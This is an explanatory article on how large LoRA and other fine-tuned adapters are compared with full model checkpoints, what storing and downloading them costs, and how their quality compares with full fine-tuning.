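# The storage and communication costs of sharing fine-tuned adapters

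## What is shared when a fine-tuned model is shared

Fine-tuning means training an already trained machine-learning model further, usually to suit it to a particular task or body of data. People who fine-tune a model often share the result, either as a complete copy of the model, a small add-on file that works only with the original, or a compressed record of what the training changed. These forms can differ in size by a factor of a thousand or more, which affects how long a download takes and how many variants of a model one server can hold. Some researchers argue that if changes to a model are small enough to exchange easily, many contributors could build models together, much as programmers build open-source software.

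### Weights, checkpoints and number formats

A large language model consists almost entirely of numbers, called weights or parameters, most of them arranged in matrices. The model turns a piece of text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by a matrix, applies a simple function and repeats this through dozens of layers. Training adjusts the weights until the output is useful. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes six large matrices in each layer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Four belong to the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another, and two to a feed-forward network, which processes each position in the text separately. A checkpoint is one or more files that record the weights at one moment in training.

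The size of a checkpoint is roughly the number of weights times the bytes each one takes. A 32-bit number takes four bytes, a 16-bit number two and a 4-bit number half a byte. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) gives 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits for Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-weight model. At 32 bits, the same weights would take 280 GB.

Quantization converts weights to a shorter format, which discards information. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, so software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale for each group to fit those values to the group's range. These scales also take up space. *Paging the Experts* (2026), an account of running a large model on an iPhone, describes a "4-bit" checkpoint with weights in groups of 64, 16-bit scaling data and some components at higher precision. With one 16-bit scale and one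 16-bit offset per group, the quantized weights average 4.5 bits each. The format on disk can also differ from the format in use. *QLoRA* (2023), a method for fine-tuning on top of a 4-bit model, stores weights in 4 bits and converts them to 16 bits for each multiplication.

### Full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning

Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, uses vast amounts of general text, and few organisations can afford it for a large model. A base model is the pretrained model from which a given round of fine-tuning starts, and it may already have been fine-tuned before. For *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 1,000 user-made add-ons from the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository of models (a model hub). The base model for these add-ons was Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, which Meta had already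 fine-tuned to follow instructions.

Full fine-tuning may change every weight of the base model. The training signal can be a set of example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) or rewards for answers the model produces (reinforcement learning, or RL). Either way, the resulting model has as many weights as the base. Training also needs far more memory than the finished model does, because the training software keeps extra numbers for every weight it may change. Li and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion weights, or about 128 GB for a model with 8 billion weights.

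Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) freezes the base model and trains a small set of parameters, usually new ones added to the model. Many people choose it because it saves memory during training. The same design also reduces how much they must later store and send, and a claim that PEFT is "cheap" may refer to either benefit.

An adapter is the small set of trained parameters that parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) produces, saved as a separate file. Older papers use the word only for small networks inserted between the layers of a model, so they may contrast "adapters" with methods whose output is now also called an adapter. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) introduced a very small kind of adapter called (IA)³, which learns vectors that rescale some of the activations in the attention and feed-forward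 parts of each layer.

According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the weights file for a shared adapter contains only the adapter's parameters. For BERT, a small, older language model, an (IA)³ adapter takes up about 260 KB, compared with about 420 MB for the model. A separate configuration file records the adapter's type and the matrices it applies to. This file usually names the base model too, although the format only recommends doing so. Anyone who downloads the adapter must get the base model separately.

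### LoRA

The most widely used PEFT method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed. Take a frozen weight matrix W with n rows and m columns. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + sBA

Here B has n rows and r columns, A has r rows and m columns, and s is a fixed scaling factor, which Hu and colleagues set to a constant divided by r. The inner dimension r is the rank. Training changes only B and A. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like its base. (If both started at zero, neither would receive any training signal.)

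A small case shows where the saving comes from. Let W be a 4 × 4 matrix and let r = 1. Suppose that training ends with the column B = (1, 0, 2, −1) and the row A = (3, 0, 1, 2), and that s = 0.5. Then sBA is

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

A rank-1 adapter for a 4 × 4 weight matrix W stores eight numbers, four in B and four in A, and their product BA gives a change for each of the sixteen weights. These changes cannot be arbitrary, because each row of BA is a multiple of A. At a higher rank r, A has r rows, and each row of BA can combine all of them. In general, B and A hold r(n + m) numbers, while an n × m matrix W holds nm. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 numbers compared with 16.8 million.

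### Adapters, task vectors and full-model deltas

An adapter holds the trained parameters themselves, whereas a task vector holds the change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defines a task vector as the value of every weight in the model after fine-tuning minus its value before. Adding the whole vector to the base model's weights gives the fine-tuned model.

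*ComPEFT* (Yadav, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) applied the definition to whichever parameters the training could change. For a LoRA, these are the entries of B and A. Since B starts at zero, its part of the task vector is the final B. A starts from random values. If A in the example began as (2.9, 0.1, 1.2, 2), its part of the task vector is (0.1, −0.1, −0.2, 0), and nobody can rebuild the adapter from that without the starting values. Liu and colleagues instead call the product sBA the task vector of a LoRA. In the example, this product has sixteen entries, while the task vector of Yadav and colleagues has eight.

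A task vector is the values of a model's trained parameters after fine-tuning minus their values before it. When the whole model is fine-tuned, the task vector has one entry for every weight and is called a full-model delta. The forms compare as follows for the 4 × 4 matrix.

| Form | What the file records | Numbers stored | What else the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete checkpoint | W′ | 16 | Nothing |
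| Full-model delta | W′ − W | 16 | The base model |
| LoRA adapter | B and A | 8 | The base model and s |
| Task vector of the LoRA | Changes to B and A | 8 | The base model, s and the starting values of A |

An uncompressed full-model delta is therefore as large as a checkpoint, and it can't be used without the base model. People compute it because many of its entries may be close to zero, which can make it easier to compress than the fine-tuned weights.

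### A LoRA folded into its base

Someone who trains a LoRA can compute W + sBA for every matrix it affects and upload the result as an ordinary model. "Folding" is a convenient word for this computation. Some software uses the term "merging" instead, but that more often means combining the parameters of several fine-tuned models or adapters into one set.

The uploaded file is a complete checkpoint, as large as the base model. The change inside it has low rank, but the file's size depends on how that change is stored. If the first row of W was (2, −1, 0.5, 3) and the first row of the new matrix is (3.5, −1, 1, 4), a reader cannot tell from these four new numbers that a rank-1 update produced them.

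Folding the adapter into the base model removes the extra multiplication by B and A, and recipients need no separate copy of the base. But folding is hard to reverse without B and A. Hu and colleagues point out that an operator who still has both can subtract their product to recover W, whereas the folding function that Hugging Face documents returns a plain model from which the user can no longer separate the adapter. A recipient who also has the base model could subtract its weights from those of the folded model and factor the difference into thin matrices. The result would be approximate if the uploader had rounded the sum to 16 bits, since rounding errors do not have low rank.

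A file with the name and format of an adapter can be large if it also contains layers that were trained in full. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes an option to train selected layers this way alongside the adapter, such as the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into word choices. With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries and a width of 4,096, the output layer alone takes about 1 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

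### Four costs

The claim that an adapter is cheap to share can refer to four different costs.

Storage is the space a file occupies for as long as someone keeps it. It grows with the number of variants, but a collection of adapters needs only one copy of each base model.

The time it takes to send a file depends on its size and the connection speed. A checkpoint with 8 billion weights at 16 bits is 16 GB and takes about 21 minutes at 100 megabits per second. According to Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, the median public adapter for a base model of that size is 160 MiB, which takes about 13 seconds at the same speed. Someone who does not yet have the base model must download it along with the first adapter, so they save time only from the second adapter onward.

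Sending updates repeatedly during training moves much more data than sharing a finished model once. When several machines train one model together, each must receive the others' changes, and ordinary training changes every weight at every step. A thousand exchanges of the 16 GB model would move 16 TB to or from each participant. Participants can reduce this by exchanging updates less often or making each update smaller. An adapter that one person trains alone and then uploads requires none of these exchanges, so its small size is not evidence of how much data joint training would move.

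Loading means transferring weights into the memory of an accelerator, the graphics processor or similar chip that runs the model. At least part of the base model must be in that memory too. A server that offers many adapters may have to swap them in and out as requests arrive, and Yadav and colleagues give the example of adapters for a 65-billion-weight model that take 3.2 GB each. An adapter's file size doesn't reliably indicate how much memory it takes once loaded. Kliukovkin found that public adapter files usually store 32-bit numbers, so they take about half as much space once a server has loaded them at 16 bits. A compressed adapter can instead take more space once loaded. Yadav and colleagues describe two encodings of the same compressed adapter, a compact one for storage and sending and a larger one that allows faster arithmetic.

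### The argument from cost

The case for building models together through cheap exchange rests on five premises.

1. A small file can hold the change that fine-tuning makes. Hu and colleagues cut the checkpoint for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB.
2. The small file loses little quality compared with full fine-tuning. The same paper reports that LoRA matched or exceeded full fine-tuning on the four families of models it tested.
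3. Further compression can shrink the file again. Yadav and colleagues report reductions of 8 to 50 times. Their compression is lossy, meaning that it recovers the original numbers only approximately; lossless compression recovers them exactly.
4. Exchanging fine-tuned models is therefore cheap.
5. The cost of exchange was a main obstacle to models built by many contributors.

The first two premises must hold for the same file, since anyone can make an adapter smaller by accepting a worse model. The third helps but isn't necessary, because the fourth could be true without it if adapters are already small enough. The fourth must be checked separately for each of the four costs.

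The fifth premise concerns why people have not built models this way, so measuring file sizes cannot establish it. It draws on *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, a 2023 article in Communications of the ACM by the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel. He proposed that communities should improve models through small patches, which are files that turn one version into another. Raffel, who also co-authored the compression work by Yadav and colleagues, argued that ordinary training is an obstacle because communicating any change requires sending the value of every parameter. Besides small updates, he listed other missing pieces, including ways to merge contributions, test them and keep versions compatible.

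## The size of an adapter and the cost of keeping and sending it

The storage and data transfer needed to exchange fine-tuned models depend first on how many parameters an adapter contains. For a LoRA, you can calculate this number before training from the rank and the shapes of the matrices it will change. The task and the amount of training data don't affect it.

### Counting the parameters

For a weight matrix that takes in d_in numbers and puts out d_out numbers, B and A together hold r × (d_in + d_out) numbers. If every matrix gets the same rank, the whole adapter holds

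P = r × Σ (d_in + d_out)

where the sum runs over all the matrices that the LoRA changes.

Llama 3.1 8B is a good worked example because many public adapters use it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a feed-forward width of 14,336. Its attention mechanism has 32 heads, which work in parallel on 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers each. The heads share 8 sets of keys and values, so the key and value matrices each output only 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers. Each layer has seven large matrices, usually called projections, which is one more than in GPT-3 because Llama's feed-forward network uses three instead of two.

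| Projection | d_in | d_out | d_in + d_out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Feed-forward gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| One layer | | | 81,920 |

Over 32 layers, this comes to 2,621,440 parameters for each unit of rank, so a rank-16 adapter has 41,943,040 parameters. At four bytes each, they take up about 168 MB, or exactly 160 MiB (an MB is one million bytes, and a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes).

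*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists 8.03 billion weights for the base model, or 16.06 GB at 16 bits each. Some download pages show a smaller figure for the same data. The four weight files in PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B Files* total 15.0 GB, which matches 16.06 billion bytes if the page uses binary units. The rank-16 adapter has 0.52% as many parameters as the model, but its file is 1.04% as large because each adapter parameter takes twice as much space as a model weight.

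The seven projections account for 6.98 billion of the model's weights. A LoRA would need a rank of about 2,660 to contain as many numbers as the matrices it changes, so at ordinary ranks an adapter is much smaller than those matrices.

Published parameter counts for a LoRA on "all layers" can differ slightly. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an AI company's account of its fine-tuning experiments, gives 0.70 billion parameters for a rank-256 LoRA on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B. A LoRA of the same rank on only the seven projections has 0.67 billion. Adding a LoRA on the output layer, which has 4,096 inputs and 128,256 outputs, would account for the difference of 0.03 billion.

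### Larger models and mixtures of experts

At a fixed rank, doubling both dimensions of a matrix quadruples the number of weights but only doubles the size of its LoRA, so adapters become smaller relative to the model as models grow wider. The formula gives the following results for the three sizes of Llama 3.1.

| Base model | Adapter parameters per unit of rank | Rank-16 adapter at 32 bits | Base model at 16 bits | Ratio |
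|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 2.6 million | 168 MB | 16 GB | 96 |
| 70B | 12.9 million | 828 MB | 140 GB | 169 |
| 405B | 39.0 million | 2.5 GB | 810 GB | 325 |

People don't keep the rank fixed, though. In Kliukovkin's census of public adapters for seven base models, ranks rise with the size of the base model, and the median is 64 for a 32-billion-weight model. At rank 64, an adapter for the 70B Llama would be 3.3 GB and the ratio would fall to 42.

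Mixture-of-experts models can have much larger adapters. These models replace each feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each. Each expert has a width of 768 inside a model of width 2,048, so adapting its three matrices takes 3 × (2,048 + 768) = 8,448 numbers per unit of rank. Across all experts and layers, that is 51.9 million, twenty times the figure for Llama 3.1 8B. A separate rank-16 LoRA on every expert would take up 3.3 GB at 32 bits, compared with 61 GB for the base model.

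Thinking Machines avoided this by dividing the rank of each expert's LoRA by the number of experts active at once, eight for this model. A nominal rank of 16 then means a rank of 2 for each expert, and the expert part of the adapter shrinks to 415 MB. Someone who reads only "rank 16" can't tell which of the two sizes to expect.

### What people upload

The formula gives an adapter's size for any settings, but sizes in practice depend on the settings people choose. On 24 November 2026, Kliukovkin listed 8,530 repositories on the Hugging Face Hub that their owners had tagged as adapters of seven widely used base models. Of these, 7,051 had a readable LoRA configuration with a valid rank. The median rank was 16, and four ranks accounted for more than 90% of the total. The sizes in this table assume a LoRA on all seven projections of Llama 3.1 8B, while the shares cover all seven base models.

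| Rank | Share of public adapters | Parameters | File at 32 bits | File at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.0% | 21.0 million | 84 MB | 42 MB |
| 16 | 40.8% | 41.9 million | 168 MB | 84 MB |
| 32 | 20.8% | 83.9 million | 336 MB | 168 MB |
| 64 | 19.0% | 167.8 million | 671 MB | 336 MB |

Only 2.1% of the adapters had a rank above 128. Most (75.4%) changed all seven projections, and 9.5% changed only the query and value projections. For Llama 3.1 8B, an adapter that changes only those two has 425,984 parameters per unit of rank, so a rank-16 file takes 26 MiB, compared with 160 MiB when all seven are changed.

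The median adapter file for a base model of about 8 billion weights is 160 MiB, exactly the size the formula gives for Llama 3.1 8B with the most common settings, which include rank 16 and 32-bit numbers. A rank-32 adapter with 16-bit numbers would be just as large, so file size alone can't identify the settings. Kliukovkin read the ranks from the configuration files and found that most weights files use 32-bit numbers.

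The census sampled repositories, and ten authors contributed 32% of them. Kliukovkin did not remove duplicates or successive checkpoints from the same training run. The exact percentages might change with a different set of base models. The typical file size is less sensitive to the sample, because halving or doubling the rank still leaves an adapter for an 8B model between 80 and 320 MiB.

These files are much larger, relative to their base models, than the best-known example. Hu and colleagues' adapter for GPT-3 took up 35 MB, about a fifth of today's median file, although GPT-3 has more than twenty times as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B. They used rank 4 and changed only the query and value matrices. With the same settings and 16-bit numbers, an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B would take up 3.4 MB, about 4,700 times less than the model, whereas the typical public adapter is about 96 times smaller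 than the model. The claim that adapters shrink a model "10,000 times" therefore applies to a very large model with a low rank and few adapted matrices.

### An unused halving

Storing the typical public adapter in 16 bits instead of 32 would halve its size without affecting most of the people who run it. Hugging Face's PEFT library, a common tool for training LoRAs, converts 16-bit adapter weights to 32 bits by default because training is typically unstable otherwise. So many uploaded files are probably 32-bit because people save adapters in the format they trained them in.

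Running an adapter rarely requires 32-bit precision. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, converts adapters to the base model's number format by default. With a 16-bit base, it discards half of every 32-bit adapter file after the user has downloaded it. If the uploader rounded the adapter to the same 16-bit format beforehand, vLLM would end up with the same numbers. Someone who wants to continue training the adapter has a reason to prefer the 32-bit file, so an uploader could offer both.

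Halving the size of one rank-16 Llama 3.1 8B adapter saves 84 MB. That is small compared with the 16 GB base model, which may be why few people bother, but the savings add up for anyone who keeps a large collection of adapters.

### The cost of many variants

Let M be the size of the base model, a the size of an adapter and N the number of fine-tuned variants. Storing every variant as a complete model takes N·M, while storing the base once with N adapters takes M + N·a. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 variants of GPT-3 would take about 354 GB with adapters, compared with 35 TB as complete models.

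For Llama 3.1 8B, with M = 16.06 GB and a = 168 MB, the totals are as follows.

| Variants | Complete copies | Base plus adapters | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 GB | 16.2 GB | None |
| 2 | 32.1 GB | 16.4 GB | 2 times |
| 10 | 161 GB | 17.7 GB | 9 times |
| 100 | 1.6 TB | 32.8 GB | 49 times |
| 1,000 | 16.1 TB | 184 GB | 87 times |

With one variant, the adapter form takes up slightly more space than a complete copy, because it needs the base model as well. The saving starts with the second variant and approaches a factor of M/a, here 96, as the collection grows. It reaches half that factor at 96 variants, when the adapters together are as large as the base model. Up to that point, the base model takes up most of the space, so a smaller adapter barely changes the total. Using 16-bit adapters would reduce the total from 17.7 GB to 16.9 GB at ten variants, and from 184 GB to 100 GB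 at a thousand.

*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun et al., 2025) describes an unnamed company with more than a thousand adapters in use. The paper's estimate for a typical case is a model of 200 billion weights, stored at 8 bits, with adapters each about 1% of its size. Five hundred of these 2 GB adapters take up 1 TB, five times as much as the 200 GB base model. Storing the same 500 variants as full copies of the model would take up 100 TB. The 1% figure is a rule of thumb that depends on the rank and on the number formats of the adapter and the base model, but it matches the typical public adapter for an 8B model.

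### Download times

At 100 megabits per second, the Llama 3.1 8B base takes 21 minutes to download, and a typical adapter adds 13 seconds. Someone who wants only one variant would finish slightly sooner by downloading a complete copy with the adapter already merged. Ten variants take about 24 minutes as one base and ten adapters, or three and a half hours as ten complete copies.

A faster connection shortens both transfer times in the same proportion, so the difference matters less. At one gigabit per second, a complete copy arrives in about two minutes. At 10 megabits per second, it takes more than three and a half hours, while the adapter takes a little over two minutes. Small files therefore help people on slow connections most, though these people also have the hardest time getting the base model.

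An adapter saves less when the alternative is a quantized copy of the full model. At 4.5 bits per weight, a complete fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B would occupy about 4.5 GB and take six minutes to transfer. A 32-bit adapter is 27 times smaller. Many people who run models on their own computers use quantized copies, so the 96-fold figure overstates what an adapter saves them.

### What a model hub charges

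Hugging Face's published prices can be used to estimate the cost of storing 1,000 variants. Free accounts get 100 GB of private storage and "best-effort" public storage, which users are asked to use responsibly beyond the first few gigabytes (Hugging Face, *Storage limits*). The PRO plan costs $9 a month (Hugging Face, *Subscribe to Pro*) and includes up to 10 TB of public and 1 TB of private storage. Subscribers can buy more public storage in blocks of 1 to 50 TB, mostly at $12 per TB per month, an option introduced in February 2026 (Hugging Face, *Changelog*, 2026). Extra private storage starts at $18 per TB per month, and the company charges for it in whole terabytes (Hugging Face, *Billing*).

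The following table shows what 1,000 rank-16 variants of Llama 3.1 8B cost one contributor. It excludes the base model, which Meta already hosts. The last two rows give the monthly bill for a PRO subscriber, or for a free account where the files fit within its private allowance.

| | Complete copies | 32-bit adapters | 16-bit adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total size | 16.06 TB | 168 GB | 84 GB |
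| At $12 per TB (public) | $193 | $2.01 | $1.01 |
| At $18 per TB (private) | $289 | $3.02 | $1.51 |
| Actual monthly bill, public | $129 | $9 | $9 |
| Actual monthly bill, private | $297 | $9 | Free |

Storing complete copies publicly requires the subscription, which covers the first 10 TB, and an additional 10 TB block. Storing them privately requires the subscription and sixteen whole terabytes at $18 each. A free account might also hold the public adapters, but that space isn't guaranteed. The private adapters take up 168 GB, so the contributor has to pay for storage beyond the free 100 GB. Halving their size to 84 GB, which was not done here, would make them fit for free.

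The saving is large for someone with a thousand variants but trivial for someone with one. A complete copy of an 8B model costs 19 cents a month at the public rate, and the free allowance may well cover it. Even a complete copy of the 405B model would cost less than $10 a month. Prices this low can hardly keep an individual from sharing a fine-tuned model. Storage cost is a more plausible obstacle for a project that keeps every revision from hundreds of contributors, because it pays to store a complete copy of each revision.

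Very large complete copies also run into file size limits. Hugging Face allows no file above 500 GB and recommends staying below 200 GB, partly because its delivery network does not keep nearby copies of huge files, which makes downloads slower. A 405B model takes up 810 GB, so it would need at least five files of the recommended size, while a typical adapter fits in one.

### Who saves

Contributors, hubs and users each count variants differently, so the same adapter saves them different amounts.

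A contributor saves time from the first upload, because the base model is already on the hub and only the adapter has to be sent. Over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second, a 168 MB adapter takes about a minute, compared with an hour and 47 minutes for a complete copy. The contributor also pays for any storage beyond the account's allowance, which gives heavy uploaders some reason to choose adapters. Hugging Face's documentation warns people who upload hundreds of automatically quantized models that these count towards their quota.

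The hub pays for free public storage. It stores each base model once for all its adapters, so N is the number of public variants of that base, and the hub's storage saving is close to the full 96-fold. We can't tell from the prices above what this storage costs the company. Its changelog describes a system that avoids storing identical pieces of data twice, so a copy can cost less to keep than its size suggests. According to Hugging Face, the company makes its money from advanced features and access to computing power, so paying customers support the free storage.

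Adapters save the hub less on traffic than on storage. Hugging Face's storage charges depend on how much an account stores, not on how often others download it, so the hub pays to send popular files. Suppose a thousand people each try ten variants of Llama 3.1 8B. Downloading complete copies would take 161 TB of traffic. Using adapters would reduce this to 17.7 TB, nearly all of it the same base model sent a thousand times. The saving is only 9-fold because it depends on how many variants each person tries, not on how many the hub stores.

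Adapters can save users download time and disk space, and the amount saved depends on the same small N. Users save the most when they compare many variants of one base model. Someone who tries ten adapters for ten different base models must download and keep all ten bases, which takes slightly more time and space than ten complete fine-tuned models would. Sharing adapters therefore works best when contributors agree on a base model.

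## How much an adapter must hold to match full fine-tuning

Small adapters save space and download time, but that is little help if they perform much worse than the fully fine-tuned models they replace. Hu and colleagues found no such gap in 2021. Later studies on harder tasks, including *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* and *LoRA Without Regret*, reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Differences in adapter rank and the amount of training data explain much of this conflict.

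### Evidence that LoRA keeps up

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRAs of ranks 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it used Tulu 3, which pairs instructions with good responses, and OpenThoughts3, which contains worked solutions to reasoning problems. It measured log loss, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text and varies more smoothly than a test score.

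The company also searched separately in each condition for the best learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a comparison at one shared rate would put one of the methods at a disadvantage.

High-rank LoRAs improved at the same pace as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank LoRAs kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. They kept improving, but each further step helped them less.

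In reinforcement learning (RL), even a rank-1 LoRA was enough to match full fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B reached the same peak accuracy with either method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Qwen3-8B gave a similar result on DeepMath, a larger and harder set. When Hugging Face repeated the Thinking Machines RL comparison on a smaller model, SmolLM3-3B, the rank-1 LoRA's average reward tracked that of full fine-tuning over 500 steps.

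*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports the SFT result. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model, and 99% for Llama 3.1 8B.

However, the adapters in these SFT experiments were much larger than the ones people usually share. The LoRA that reached 99% on Llama 3.1 8B trained 4.5% as many parameters as the model has, compared with 0.52% for a typical rank-16 adapter. Hugging Face's guide to the Thinking Machines results recommends rank 256 for SFT and ranks 1 to 32 for RL. A rank-256 LoRA on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B is 1.4 GB at 16 bits or 2.8 GB at 32 bits, only 11 or 6 times smaller than the base model. Few public adapters have such a high rank. The strongest evidence of equal quality in SFT therefore doesn't apply to the adapters that give the 96-fold saving, unless the training set is small enough for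 rank 16.

### Settings that put LoRA behind

LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when Thinking Machines trained with large batches, where the model processes many examples before each update. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the gap widened as the batch grew, and a higher rank didn't close it. The company thinks this is probably because a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so most people can avoid the problem by using them.

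The choice of which matrices to adapt matters more for shared files. A rank-256 LoRA on only the attention matrices of Llama 3.1 8B did worse than a rank-128 LoRA on only the feed-forward matrices, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters. Adding the attention matrices to a feed-forward LoRA did not improve results. Public adapters that change only attention's query and value matrices therefore probably have somewhat lower quality in exchange for their smaller size.

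A badly chosen learning rate can make LoRA look worse than it is. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying prompts by safety. At the learning rates fixed in advance, ten of fifteen LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. Both rates were later found to be four times too high, which lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 percentage points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2.

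How the best learning rate changes with rank depends on how the LoRA update is scaled. Thinking Machines divided the update by the rank and found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Without that division, the best rate falls as the rank rises, according to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026). Someone who tests several ranks at one learning rate may therefore be measuring the effect of the learning rate rather than the rank.

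### The dispute about scores

The best-known evidence against LoRA is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), in which Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics with LoRAs of ranks 16, 64 and 256. They searched for the best learning rate for each method. They trained some models on questions with answers, as in ordinary SFT, and others on up to 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of plain text. The second kind of training, called continued pretraining, is much closer to how developers build a base model.

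The table shows the best scores. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Training data | Test | Rank-256 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions and answers (73 million tokens) | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics questions and answers (103 million tokens) | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Python code (up to 20 billion tokens) | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
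| Mathematical web pages (up to 20 billion tokens) | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |

When trained on questions and answers, a rank-256 LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning. On billions of tokens of plain text, it did clearly worse, and the gap grew with more data. Full fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens of code did roughly as well as LoRA on 20 billion. Thinking Machines agrees that LoRA does worse in training that resembles pretraining.

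The papers differ on low ranks in supervised fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues trained adapters for four passes through the programming questions and measured scores of 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64, both well below full fine-tuning. In mathematics, rank 64 scored 62.4%, which was much closer to full fine-tuning. On a broad mixture of conversations and other tasks, even their lower ranks matched full fine-tuning. A rank that works for general instructions can therefore be too low for code, at least with this older base model.

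The two studies also used different measures. Thinking Machines used log loss for SFT, while a HumanEval answer counts only if the program passes all its tests. A small difference in loss could produce a large difference in HumanEval score, so an adapter that nearly matches full fine-tuning on loss may still solve fewer problems.

### The dispute about the weights

Two models can get the same score on a task even though training changed their weights differently. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) studied this in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces. Each piece has a strength, called a singular value, and a pair of directions, called singular vectors.

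Full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to the strongest pieces already in a matrix, while LoRA often added strong new pieces whose directions resembled none of the originals. The paper calls these new directions intruder dimensions. A singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. A similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. In Llama 2 7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but a mathematics model with a rank of 2,048 had none.

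In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Shuttleworth and colleagues accept that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on the task it trains for. Their LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a small language model, reached equal accuracy on six classification tasks. But they question whether equal accuracy makes the models equivalent.

The difference in structure affects forgetting, the loss of abilities the base model had. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues found the same even at equal task accuracy, except that LoRA models trained at high learning rates had many intruders and forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones.

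One experiment tested whether intruders cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In a rank-256 mathematics model, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength cut forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening comparable original directions made forgetting worse.

This matters most when people add one adapter after another. The same researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each LoRA into the model before starting the next. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at low ranks. A chain of merged adapters is therefore not a good substitute for full fine-tuning, even though a single adapter can be.

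Biderman and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from those of a model fully fine-tuned on code. Capturing 90% of the variation in the difference required a rank 10 to 100 times higher than the usual LoRA ranks. Adding small random noise to a matrix produces a similar pattern, so this result doesn't prove that a good model needs such a high rank. Full fine-tuning may produce high-rank changes simply because nothing limits their rank.

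### One bit per answer

Thinking Machines explains the success of rank 1 in RL by the small amount of information that this kind of training provides. In policy-gradient RL, the model writes an answer, a program scores it, and training makes similar answers more or less likely. One answer with its score is an episode. In simplified form, the resulting update is

G = S × Adv

Here S is the direction to move the weights to make this answer more likely. It depends on the model and the answer, but not on the score. Adv, the advantage, is the score minus the average score of other answers to the same problem. All the information in the update about which answers are correct must therefore come through the advantage. If an answer can only be right or wrong, the advantage provides roughly one bit per episode, however long the answer is.

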